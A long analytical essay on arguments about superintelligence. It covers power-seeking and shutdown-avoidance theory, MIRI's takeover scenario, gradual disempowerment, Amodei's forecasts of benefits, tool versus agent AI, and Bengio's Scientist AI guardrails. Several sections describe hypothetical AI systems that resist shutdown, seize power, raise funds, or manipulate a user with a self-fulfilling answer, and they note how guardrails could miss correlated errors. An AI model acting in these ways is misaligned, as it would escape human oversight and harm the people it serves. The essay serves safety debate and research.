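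Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument needs the third claim, but the coffee robot example supports only the first.

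In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument by counting goals. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. Each possible ranking of the four states represents a different goal. Being switched off ranks first in only a quarter of them, so an agent would prefer to stay on under the other three quarters. The more states an agent can reach by staying on, the larger that majority becomes.

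Thorstad replies that shuffling values reveals little about an agent that has learned its values through training. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that isn't a matter of luck just because there are many crimes he could have preferred. He also imagines replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states in which an agent could do things like count sheep forever. By the same method, most agents would choose to go there, so either engineers have found an easy way to make AI safe or counting options is a poor way to predict behavior.

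*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown makes success less likely. This argument does not depend on how many other possible goals a shutdown would hinder. But the paper concedes that it establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown and does not predict that an agent will act on it.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the third premise. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and shows that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to favor power in this sense. In many situations, though, nobody can say which option offers more power. An agent that likes most outcomes wants protection against the few it hates, while one that likes only a few wants a better chance of getting them.

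The theory is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Such power would tempt nearly every agent that maximizes expected value, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The third premise therefore depends partly on the fourth. An AI that would probably succeed in taking over has much more reason to try than one surrounded by well-matched rivals, which might gain little by trying.

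### Playing against a stronger opponent

Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even without knowing which moves it will make. MIRI expects that a superintelligence would likewise beat humans in the wider world by means they couldn't predict. It asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that waiting for experiments would slow them down, but expects them to compensate by planning carefully, running simulations and working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can complete experiments sooner.

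Chess, however, gives both players the same pieces. A new superintelligence would have no factories or army, and people could limit its access to other resources. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power matters most here. MIRI replies that people build AI because they want it to change the world, so they give it the access it needs. A system buried underground without any connections would be safe but useless. A superintelligence might also raise money for itself. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares point to a language model with an account on X that came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after it asked its audience for funds to hire a server.

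MIRI is probably right about the commercial pressure to connect these systems to everything, but companies still choose what to connect, just as the donors chose to pay. The fourth premise is more convincing for a superintelligence that people have already given access to their laboratories and factories than for one they have just switched on.

Some critics accept this premise and doubt the others. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, grants that it would be "game over" if a superintelligence could carry out long-term plans and had no particular wish for people to live happily. The reviewer wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to defend the assumptions that lead to that scenario much more thoroughly. A commenter on MIRI's essay, posted on the forum LessWrong as *the problem*, objected that it relied heavily on a very fast transition. The commenter thought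 it would be much harder to judge whether a takeover was likely if researchers first had three years to work on nearly human-level systems.

### Amodei's complaint and Häggström's reply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which is trying to build very powerful AI, distrusts this style of argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that people who don't work on AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong, and how hard it is to predict a model's behavior from first principles.

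His more specific reason is that the takeover argument depends on a model single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or *personas*, from the enormous body of human writing they learn from. Later training seems to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal, and it can also teach a model how to go about a job. A coffee robot trained this way might leave its switch alone because it has learned to be the kind of assistant that doesn't jam switches.

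Amodei still thinks such models could be dangerous. A persona could be paranoid or violent. A model might learn to rebel from science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating every other player. He thinks some of the strange behaviors that emerge in training could plausibly be both persistent and destructive, which would create an existential danger in a very capable system. He rejects both the argument from first principles that this is inevitable, or even probable, and the idea that AI could no more go rogue than a robot vacuum cleaner.

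In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström calls Amodei's dismissal of the theory a mixture of "it's complicated" and an appeal to authority. If Amodei's work has given him reason to think the predictions will turn out wrong in humanity's favor, Häggström writes, Amodei owes everyone the concrete reasoning. Häggström also considers it uncharitable to say the theory predicts that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity.

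The demand for reasons is fair, particularly since Amodei's experience comes from models that were not able to seize power. But the finding about personas is a concrete reason, and Häggström doesn't address it. The finding is limited, though, because it describes current training methods. Amodei himself says that models become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, and a helpful persona might not survive much heavier training for results. Häggström may be right about "inevitably" where the early theory is concerned, but the word reasonably describes the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

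### Losing control without a rebellion

The four premises all concern an agent that ends up working against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that humans could lose control without any such agent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose influence, and eventually have no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone does not cause this loss of control, because people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

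A hypothetical city uses AI to draft its annual budget. At first, officials check each draft closely and change a good deal before the council votes. The drafts improve, and an official who wants to overrule one has to explain why. Eventually the people who know how to write a budget retire, and the city saves money by not replacing them. Twenty years later the council still votes every spring, but it couldn't produce an alternative budget, even though the software has never disobeyed an instruction or pursued an aim of its own.

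That software is still a tool rather than an agent, because a person takes the final step. But that person may have very little control. The council, for example, approves the software's proposals without knowing enough to judge them.

If the software remains a tool, the council can still reject next year's draft without having to overcome a system that resists, and it can start training budget officials again. Training them may take years, but it is possible as long as someone still knows how to do the work. If AI took over nearly every skilled job, there might be nobody left to teach them.

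## The case that the opportunity is as large as the disruption

People who want superintelligence and people who fear it often agree about what it could do. In the abstract of his 2003 paper, Bostrom predicted that superintelligence would bring "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields" because it would do research with superhuman efficiency. He also warned that it might become unstoppably powerful, partly through the technologies it could develop. Both predictions rest on the same ability to do research. A system that could design a vaccine nobody had thought of could probably design a new virus too. Holders of the third position conclude that anyone who fears superintelligence for its power has just as much reason to want it.

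Dario Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of AI. He published *Machines of Loving Grace*, on what could go right, in 2024, more than a year before *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks. Both essays use the term "powerful AI" rather than "superintelligence" and define it the same way. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and would complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the 2024 essay this country cures diseases, while in the later one Amodei asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser who has to work out who could give orders to its 50 million inhabitants and what those inhabitants want.

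Some advocates outside the AI companies think the fears get too much attention. Arena's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also posted in March 2025, calls it unhealthy that people have fixated on AI's risks more than on those of any earlier general-purpose technology. It asks why anyone should bear the risks, and dismisses the usual answers, such as "curing disease", as platitudes. Rafizadeh (2026), in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, accepts that the risks are serious but wants more discussion of problems that people might otherwise need centuries to solve. The unusual amount of worry may be justified, since the technology may be unusually dangerous. But it is fair to ask exactly what the benefits would be, and Amodei's 2024 essay gives one of the most detailed answers.

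### What extra intelligence can speed up

Amodei asks how much difference more intelligence would make to a particular task. It would add little in a laboratory that is waiting for its mice to grow old, just as another pilot would add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He rejects as extreme both the forecast that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the forecast that it would add very little because progress depends on data and social change.

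He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system. Processes in the outside world take time, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have more theories than their accelerators can test. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for any intelligence to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and fears, some of them sensible, and the laws of physics set limits that no system can get around.

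Narayanan and Kapoor point to many of the same obstacles when they predict that AI's effects will take decades. Amodei expects a sufficiently capable system to find ways around some of them, for example by inventing cell experiments that replace slower animal experiments. The two sides disagree largely about how soon that would happen.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's most detailed argument is about biology, where he used to work. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things. One of his examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters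 more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so copies of an AI could work on them at the same time.

He guesses that powerful AI would make these discoveries at least ten times as often. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments can't start until others have finished.

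He thinks clinical trials would slow things down less than many people expect. In his view, they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

The results he imagines include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's and most genetic diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to 150. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make the list.

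Some of the trends he cites support his case less than he suggests. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If that continued, they would be about 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after a century, and would take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%. Reaching his 95% figure sooner would therefore take discoveries that beat the trend, as well as faster progress along it. He also notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. But much of that gain, as he acknowledges, came from saving children, which tells us little about whether anyone can slow aging in adults.

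Amodei means a "virtual biologist" that decides which experiments to run, carries them out with laboratory robots or directs human staff, and invents new methods, rather than software that analyzes data. His forecast therefore depends on AI having the kind of agency that MIRI fears. Yet his best existing example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. He calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", so it is good evidence that AI can help biologists but much weaker evidence that it can replace them.

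### Mental health, poverty, peace and work

By the same reasoning, Amodei expects 5 to 10 years of AI-assisted neuroscience to produce cures or very effective treatments for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. Conditions that involve the brain's structure, which may include psychopathy, could be harder to treat.

He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and depend on what people and governments are willing to do. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, helped by cheap methods such as a single-dose malaria vaccine. Annual output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year across the developing world, twice the rate several East Asian countries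 achieved in the late 20th century. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Ignoring population growth, $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so ten years is more realistic than five, even at that growth rate.

Faster growth also wouldn't ensure that everyone shared in it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes policies to spread the benefits. According to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, they include a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Gardels thinks the proposals deserve attention but warns readers to suspect a technology company of serving its own interests. OpenAI compares the task to the reforms that followed industrialization, which took decades of political effort.

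Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy in the way he expects it to favor health. It could help both sides in any conflict, and it would make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain a decisive military lead, then share the benefits with countries that support it. He counts this outcome as a benefit, but any country on the losing side would see it as a threat. The Arena essay asks how China would react to such a plan, and whether it might start a war.

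He finds the future of work the hardest subject to predict. He isn't very worried that people will lose their sense of meaning, since they already enjoy games and sports that others play much better. But he expects AI to eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he doesn't know what should replace it. A universal basic income might be a small part of the answer.

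### What AI had delivered by December 2026

In early November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open mathematical problem about quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system, which the startup Physical Superintelligence ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question cannot, on most random inputs, manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

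The system worked as an agent, since it pursued an objective for days, but it produced only an argument for people to check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that a computer program certified the proof and human experts worked through it until they understood it. An agent that ran drug trials for three days would be much harder to check, and its mistakes could hurt someone before anyone noticed them.

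AI has also improved hurricane forecasts, as a tool for human forecasters. Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead as accurately, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). That could give a coastal city an extra day to prepare with an equally accurate forecast. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model also predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The center's forecasters use the model alongside others and decide what to tell the public.

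Medicine matters most to Amodei's case, but results there are still incomplete. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that the agency should decide on in early 2027. At least two earlier candidates had failed, one in the first phase of human trials. In July, Bilodeau was still looking to a few closely watched candidates for evidence of how well the approach works (*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026).

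Most drugs fail in trials, whoever designs them. According to the FDA's general figures, about 70% pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third. Together, these rates mean that about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials succeed. AI could do a great deal of good by raising that number, but one approval wouldn't be enough to show that it had done so.

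There is also no agreement on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as "AI-discovered". AI might identify a target in the body, design a molecule or predict how the molecule will behave. Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Software that does these jobs is a tool as long as chemists decide what to make and doctors run the trials.

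None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, because his 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. Today's best systems can prove famous conjectures, but they fall short of professional standards on work that needs judgment. The evidence so far is stronger for his claim that AI can speed up research than for his claim that it will soon produce cures.

### Would more intelligence solve the problem?

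*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, challenges the idea that superintelligence would solve humanity's largest problems. In particular, it argues against companies using more energy on AI now, which would worsen climate change, in the hope that a superintelligence will later fix the climate.

Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities suited to their own lives, so it makes little sense to rank their intelligence on one scale. Similarly, a system could be far better than people at some kinds of thinking and still lack whatever would help to end poverty. A vastly intelligent system that took centuries to calculate an answer would be no use either. Advocates therefore need to say which abilities would solve which problem, but the chapter finds that they rarely do.

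The chapter also argues that problems such as climate change and poverty are hard partly because solving them requires many people and governments to coordinate and act against their short-term interests. Any plan would also have to be effective, affordable and morally acceptable. There may be no such plan for a superintelligence to find, and if there is, someone still has to persuade governments to adopt it. The Arena essay, despite its enthusiasm for AI, raises a similar problem with medicine. If every patient received a different drug, nobody could test each one in an ordinary clinical trial, so current policy would have to change.

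This is a strong objection to the broadest promises, and Amodei's falling confidence as he moves from biology to government suggests that he partly agrees. It is less convincing about disease. Agreement alone can't cure Alzheimer's, because scientists don't know enough about what causes it. The chapter's doubts about AI's abilities are also outdated, because they rely on studies of much weaker models. But some benefits don't require superintelligence. Amodei himself notes that many existing health measures have yet to reach everyone who needs them. More money and better organization could change that without any new invention.

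If solving problems that people can't requires the freedom to set new goals, as the chapter claims, then the benefit and the danger are linked, because a system with that freedom could also set goals that are bad for people. The chapter may exaggerate how much freedom is necessary, since AlphaFold set no goals and still solved a problem that people had failed to solve for decades, but its claim is harder to dismiss for a virtual biologist.

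### The best worlds are also the most dangerous

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) makes a similar connection without relying on any theory of intelligence. He observes that the gains and dangers of AI are correlated. If AI turns out to be only moderately capable, it will probably neither transform living standards nor threaten humanity. The futures in which it makes people dramatically richer also seem the most likely to involve existential risk. Jones weighs the gains against this risk in a model of economic growth.

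Because the benefit and the risk are correlated, it is a mistake to average each separately and then combine them. Suppose AI is equally likely to be moderate or transformative. Moderate AI brings a benefit of 2 and no risk of catastrophe. Transformative AI brings a benefit of 100, but has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that wipes out the benefit. The average benefit is 51 and the average risk is 10%, which combine to give an expected benefit of about 46. The correct figure is 41, because all of the risk falls in the scenario with most of the benefit. This calculation includes the benefits lost in a catastrophe but not the further harm it would do.

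### What equal stakes would justify

Suppose success would be better than holding back by an amount B, and a catastrophe would be worse by an amount L. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected gain from going ahead is (1 − p) × B − p × L. This is positive only when p is below B/(B + L), the *break-even risk*.

If the opportunity is as large as the possible loss, the break-even risk is 50%, and going ahead is a good bet only if the risk is lower than that. If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the break-even risk falls to 10%. So even if the opportunity is as large as the danger, the most important question is still how likely the danger is.

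Jones's correlation complicates matters, because more powerful AI could raise both the benefit and the risk. Suppose the benefit B is 1, the loss L is 9 and the risk is 5%, so that going ahead has an expected value of 0.5. A more powerful system doubles B to 2, which raises the break-even risk from 10% to about 18%. If it also raises the actual risk to 20%, the expected value falls to −0.2 despite the larger benefit.

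Amodei thinks market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, unless the risks derail everything, so he puts more effort into reducing the risks. He does not argue that the size of the benefits is enough to justify the danger. He writes that if people act "decisively and carefully", the odds of overcoming the risks are good. But even an 80% chance of success, which most people would call good odds, would be too low if the loss from failure were nine times the gain from success.

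Amodei estimates that human scientists would make much the same medical progress on their own in 50 to 100 years. If so, B is only the value of getting the cures decades sooner. That would still be enormous for people who would otherwise die waiting, which leads Bostrom to compare superintelligence to risky surgery. But extinction would also prevent human scientists from ever finding those cures, so anyone who cares about later generations has a reason to make L much larger than B.

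B shrinks further if safer systems could deliver some of the same benefits. For example, when the loss is nine times the gain, the break-even risk for building a superintelligence would fall from 10% to 5% if AI that never acted on its own could provide half of that gain.

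## Whether the benefits can be had from AI that only advises

Supporters of tool AI think people could get much of the benefit expected from superintelligence from systems that only predict, explain and plan. Critics doubt that advice from a very capable system would be safe. Many also doubt that customers would settle for advice when they could buy agents from a competing company.

### Two programs with the same first step

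Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He had discussed it a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky had in mind a system that nobody would need to restrain. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about his critique, quotes the two procedures he used to define the difference:

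| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Work out from the data which action would most increase some chosen quantity | The same |
| Step 2 | Describe that action to the user, with its likely effects and the best alternatives | Carry out the action |

His main example was Google Maps. In a passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, he wrote that it is much better than he is at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone. He also wrote that programmers can often choose whether a program carries out the best option it finds or only displays it. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered aloud in the studio, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He expected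 advanced AI to display its results like this by default.

*Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking an AI for a way to prevent human suffering. Step 1 might produce two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and keep people young forever. An agent might carry out the first, since dead people don't suffer, whereas a person who read both would choose the second. This safeguard works here because the terrible plan is short and easy to understand. If it ran to thousands of pages, a person might approve it without realizing what it would do.

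### When the report is the dangerous part

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that both steps are harder than they seem. The system would have to work out what the user wants, predict what different actions would do, search for a good plan and explain it. A program can report a route by drawing a line on a map, but to report a plan for curing cancer, it has to pick a few facts out of billions and put them into words, and its choice will affect what the listener does. It therefore needs a model of the listener and some standard for a good explanation. A system that searches for the explanation that scores highest by that standard is optimizing its effect on a person, even if it only produces text.

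He adapted an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is no way, that he will die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by despairing and taking his own life. His death would end the disease at no cost and make the forecast true, so the answer scores perfectly on cost and accuracy.

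Changing the standard creates other problems. If the system scores answers by how good the outcome is, it may tell a lie that leads to a better outcome. If it scores them by how happy the user ends up, it may talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not think any particular failure was certain. He allowed that an advice-only system might be the best choice, but he thought making one safe would take much the same expertise as making a safe agent.

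His other main objection was that people can't check answers they don't understand. The chess computer Deep Blue's only explanation for a move would have been a search through billions of positions. Similarly, if a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no biologist could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted.

This objection is weaker in some fields than others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at negligible cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. But nobody has to understand the answer to test it. Doctors can give the protein to volunteers and see whether their tumors shrink. People would still have to trust the AI when a trial could miss harm that takes 20 years to appear, or when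 no trial is possible, as with a plan to cool the whole planet.

The disease example depends on a system that chooses its words for their effect on the listener. Google Maps doesn't do that, but modern chatbots come closer, because their developers train them partly on whether people like their answers. An adviser's safety therefore depends on how it learns as well as on what it is allowed to do.

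### Many narrow services, or two qualities out of three

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questions the assumption that all this ability must belong to one system. He objects that studies of superintelligence usually picture a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. He proposes *comprehensive AI services*, in which many systems each perform a limited task, including developing new services.

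A hospital looking for a new antibiotic might use one service to search past research, another to propose molecules and a third to predict which would be toxic. Each would stop when it finished its task. Together, such services could outperform people in practically every field without any of them pursuing a goal beyond its own task. They might be too loosely connected to count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

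Drexler did not want to ban agents, which he regarded as one kind of product among many. The scheme's weakness is that services are easy to connect. A programmer could write a short script that passes each service's output to the next, orders the most promising molecule from a supplier and starts again with the test results. The combined system would be an agent, even though each part was a tool. The scheme stays close to tool AI only if people keep making the decisions between one service and the next.

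The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building them. He would allow a driverless car because it isn't general, and a brilliant adviser because it isn't autonomous. His limit is more permissive than Karnofsky's because it lets machines act for themselves within a narrow field. Aguirre also accepts that people won't stick to tools unless the law gives them a reason to, and his proposals include limits on computing power and strict legal liability for developers.

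### How Scientist AI would learn

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, wants to change how the adviser is trained. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, with a *world model* that generates theories to explain data and an *inference machine* that uses those theories to answer questions. They suggested using it to help human scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and to help researchers work out how to build a superintelligence more safely.

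Developers train today's chatbots to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, argues that a model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that one trained to please them may flatter or deceive. In July 2026 Bengio's team published a more detailed design meant to avoid both problems.

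That design begins with a step called *contextualization*, which changes how the training data record people's claims. If thousands of people write on a health forum that a supplement cured their migraines, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar posts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording only that certain people made this claim on certain dates. That the supplement works would be a separate statement of unknown truth, which the system would have to consider as one possible explanation for the posts. Other explanations might be that migraines often fade on their own or that the seller wrote the posts.

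A *predictor* then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Its estimate is meant to match the result of Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a statement was at the start with how well it explains the evidence. Suppose the supplement had a 5% chance of working before anyone read the forum, and posts like these were twice as likely if it worked as if it didn't. The rule would raise the chance to about 9.5%. Exact calculations are impossible for most questions, so a neural network approximates them. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate steps, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. A user can read those steps like the sketch of a proof.

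The most important rule is that developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never adjust it based on what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. Suppose two versions of the predictor are equally accurate, but one tends to make its users dependent on it. Training on user approval might favor that version, because dependent users give it high ratings. Training that ignores consequences does not directly favor either.

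This directly answers Yudkowsky's disease example, since nothing in the training rewards an answer for what the patient does next. But it doesn't solve the problem of forecasts that make themselves true. If the system gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors stay calm and the forecast may be about right, but a forecast of 90% may also be about right, because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. Accuracy alone is therefore no basis for preferring one forecast to the other.

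In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system about an imaginary world in which it didn't exist or had no influence. In the newer design, ordinary code around the predictor picks one of the consistent forecasts by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm. Yudkowsky was right that something has to choose what effect the answer will have, but in the newer design people can read and change the rule for choosing.

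### The guardrail and the safety proof

Before releasing an answer, the system also uses its predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. For example, engineers might decide to block any answer that would at least double the odds. An answer that raised the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 would roughly triple the odds, so the system would block it.

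Because the rule compares ratios, it can give strange results when the risk is already high. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 60% would increase the odds by only half, so the rule would allow it. Engineers could set the limit lower, but they would also need to track the total, because many small increases could add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the extra risk from a whole deployment, but they acknowledge that the rule for individual answers doesn't guarantee that the deployment stays within that limit.

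The guardrail is only as good as the predictor's estimates, so they also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger. They sort all possible predictors into groups with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in any group is dangerous and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

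Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards consequences, and *R* to be small because a serious harm would take many mistakes in the same direction. They give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making every one would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

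The illustration is much less reassuring if the mistakes share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the predictor fails to recognize a certain kind of manipulative flattery. If all 10,000 messages used that flattery, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, and they accept that dangerous predictors could be less rare if harmful errors happen to lie where training error barely changes. The theorem doesn't give a value for *R*, and they write that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Testers might find enough dangerous predictors to prove that *R* is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

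The argument also covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around it. Such an agent might be simple to build. A program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to make money and then carry it out. The program and the predictor together would be an agent, even though the predictor itself would still have no goal.

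### What exists so far

Scientist AI was still mostly a design in late 2026. The July paper lists what contextualization has to achieve but doesn't contain a finished algorithm for it and leaves most testing to future work. In late November, LawZero's research page presented design papers and one experiment, which tested existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models rather than Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, and the models could often identify which sentence it was. That may help researchers learn whether a model can detect when it is being trained.

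LawZero has the money to attempt one. It began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and in July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to help train and evaluate the main components. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the two countries committed 300 million Canadian dollars in September to pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring account from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can compare Scientist AI's abilities with those of the best agents.

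### The cost of waiting for a person

Even a safe and capable AI adviser might not sell. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that advice is usually a substitute for what customers want. People look up directions because they want to be somewhere else, and most would be happier if the car took them there. Yudkowsky had made a similar point, noting that existing software rearranges a computer's memory and adjusts a car's fuel mixture without requiring approval each time.

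Branwen's strongest economic argument is about speed and uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five for analysis and five for a person to review it. If AI did the analysis instantly, the job would still take five hours, only twice as fast as before. If review took one hour of the ten, the job could run up to ten times as fast. To make it a hundred times as fast, the reviewer would have to finish in six minutes.

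If human review takes a share *h* of the original time, speeding up the rest can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if the machine's part takes 10% of the time and human review takes the other 90%, making the machine's part instant saves one hour in ten and raises output by about 11%.

In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, so no firm has time for much review. Branwen gives this as a reason people struggle to intervene when a program goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

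Hiring more reviewers lets a company finish more jobs but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. This helps a laboratory with many separate projects, but not a trader who needs each decision quickly. Waiting for a person also slows medical research very little, at least for now. If a mouse experiment takes 90 days and a scientist spends one day deciding whether to run it, taking her out of the decision would save about 1% of the time. Zitnik's proposal for AI-driven biomedical research accordingly leaves the choice of experiments to scientists.

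Faster experiments would change that. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, describes early work that connects AI to automated laboratories, so that the system can design an experiment, run it and use the results to plan the next. The faster the experiments became, the more a scientist would slow the work by approving each one. If an experiment took one hour and her approval took a full day, the cycle would be 25 times as long.

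Branwen also expects people to become worse at reviewing as they rely on the machine. Human players once improved on chess programs by choosing among their suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games between such teams. A company whose reviewers add errors has little commercial reason to keep them, although it may still need someone who can stop the system.

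### Do agents also think better?

Branwen's second argument would apply even if nobody cared about speed. He expects agents to become more intelligent than tools because agents can choose what to learn from and how to use their computing time.

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 concentrations of a disinfectant and wants the weakest one that kills a bacterium. If she must choose all her tests in advance, she may need to try nearly every concentration. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about ten tests. Branwen cites similar gains in statistics, where experiments that adapt to their results can often use a fraction of the usual trials.

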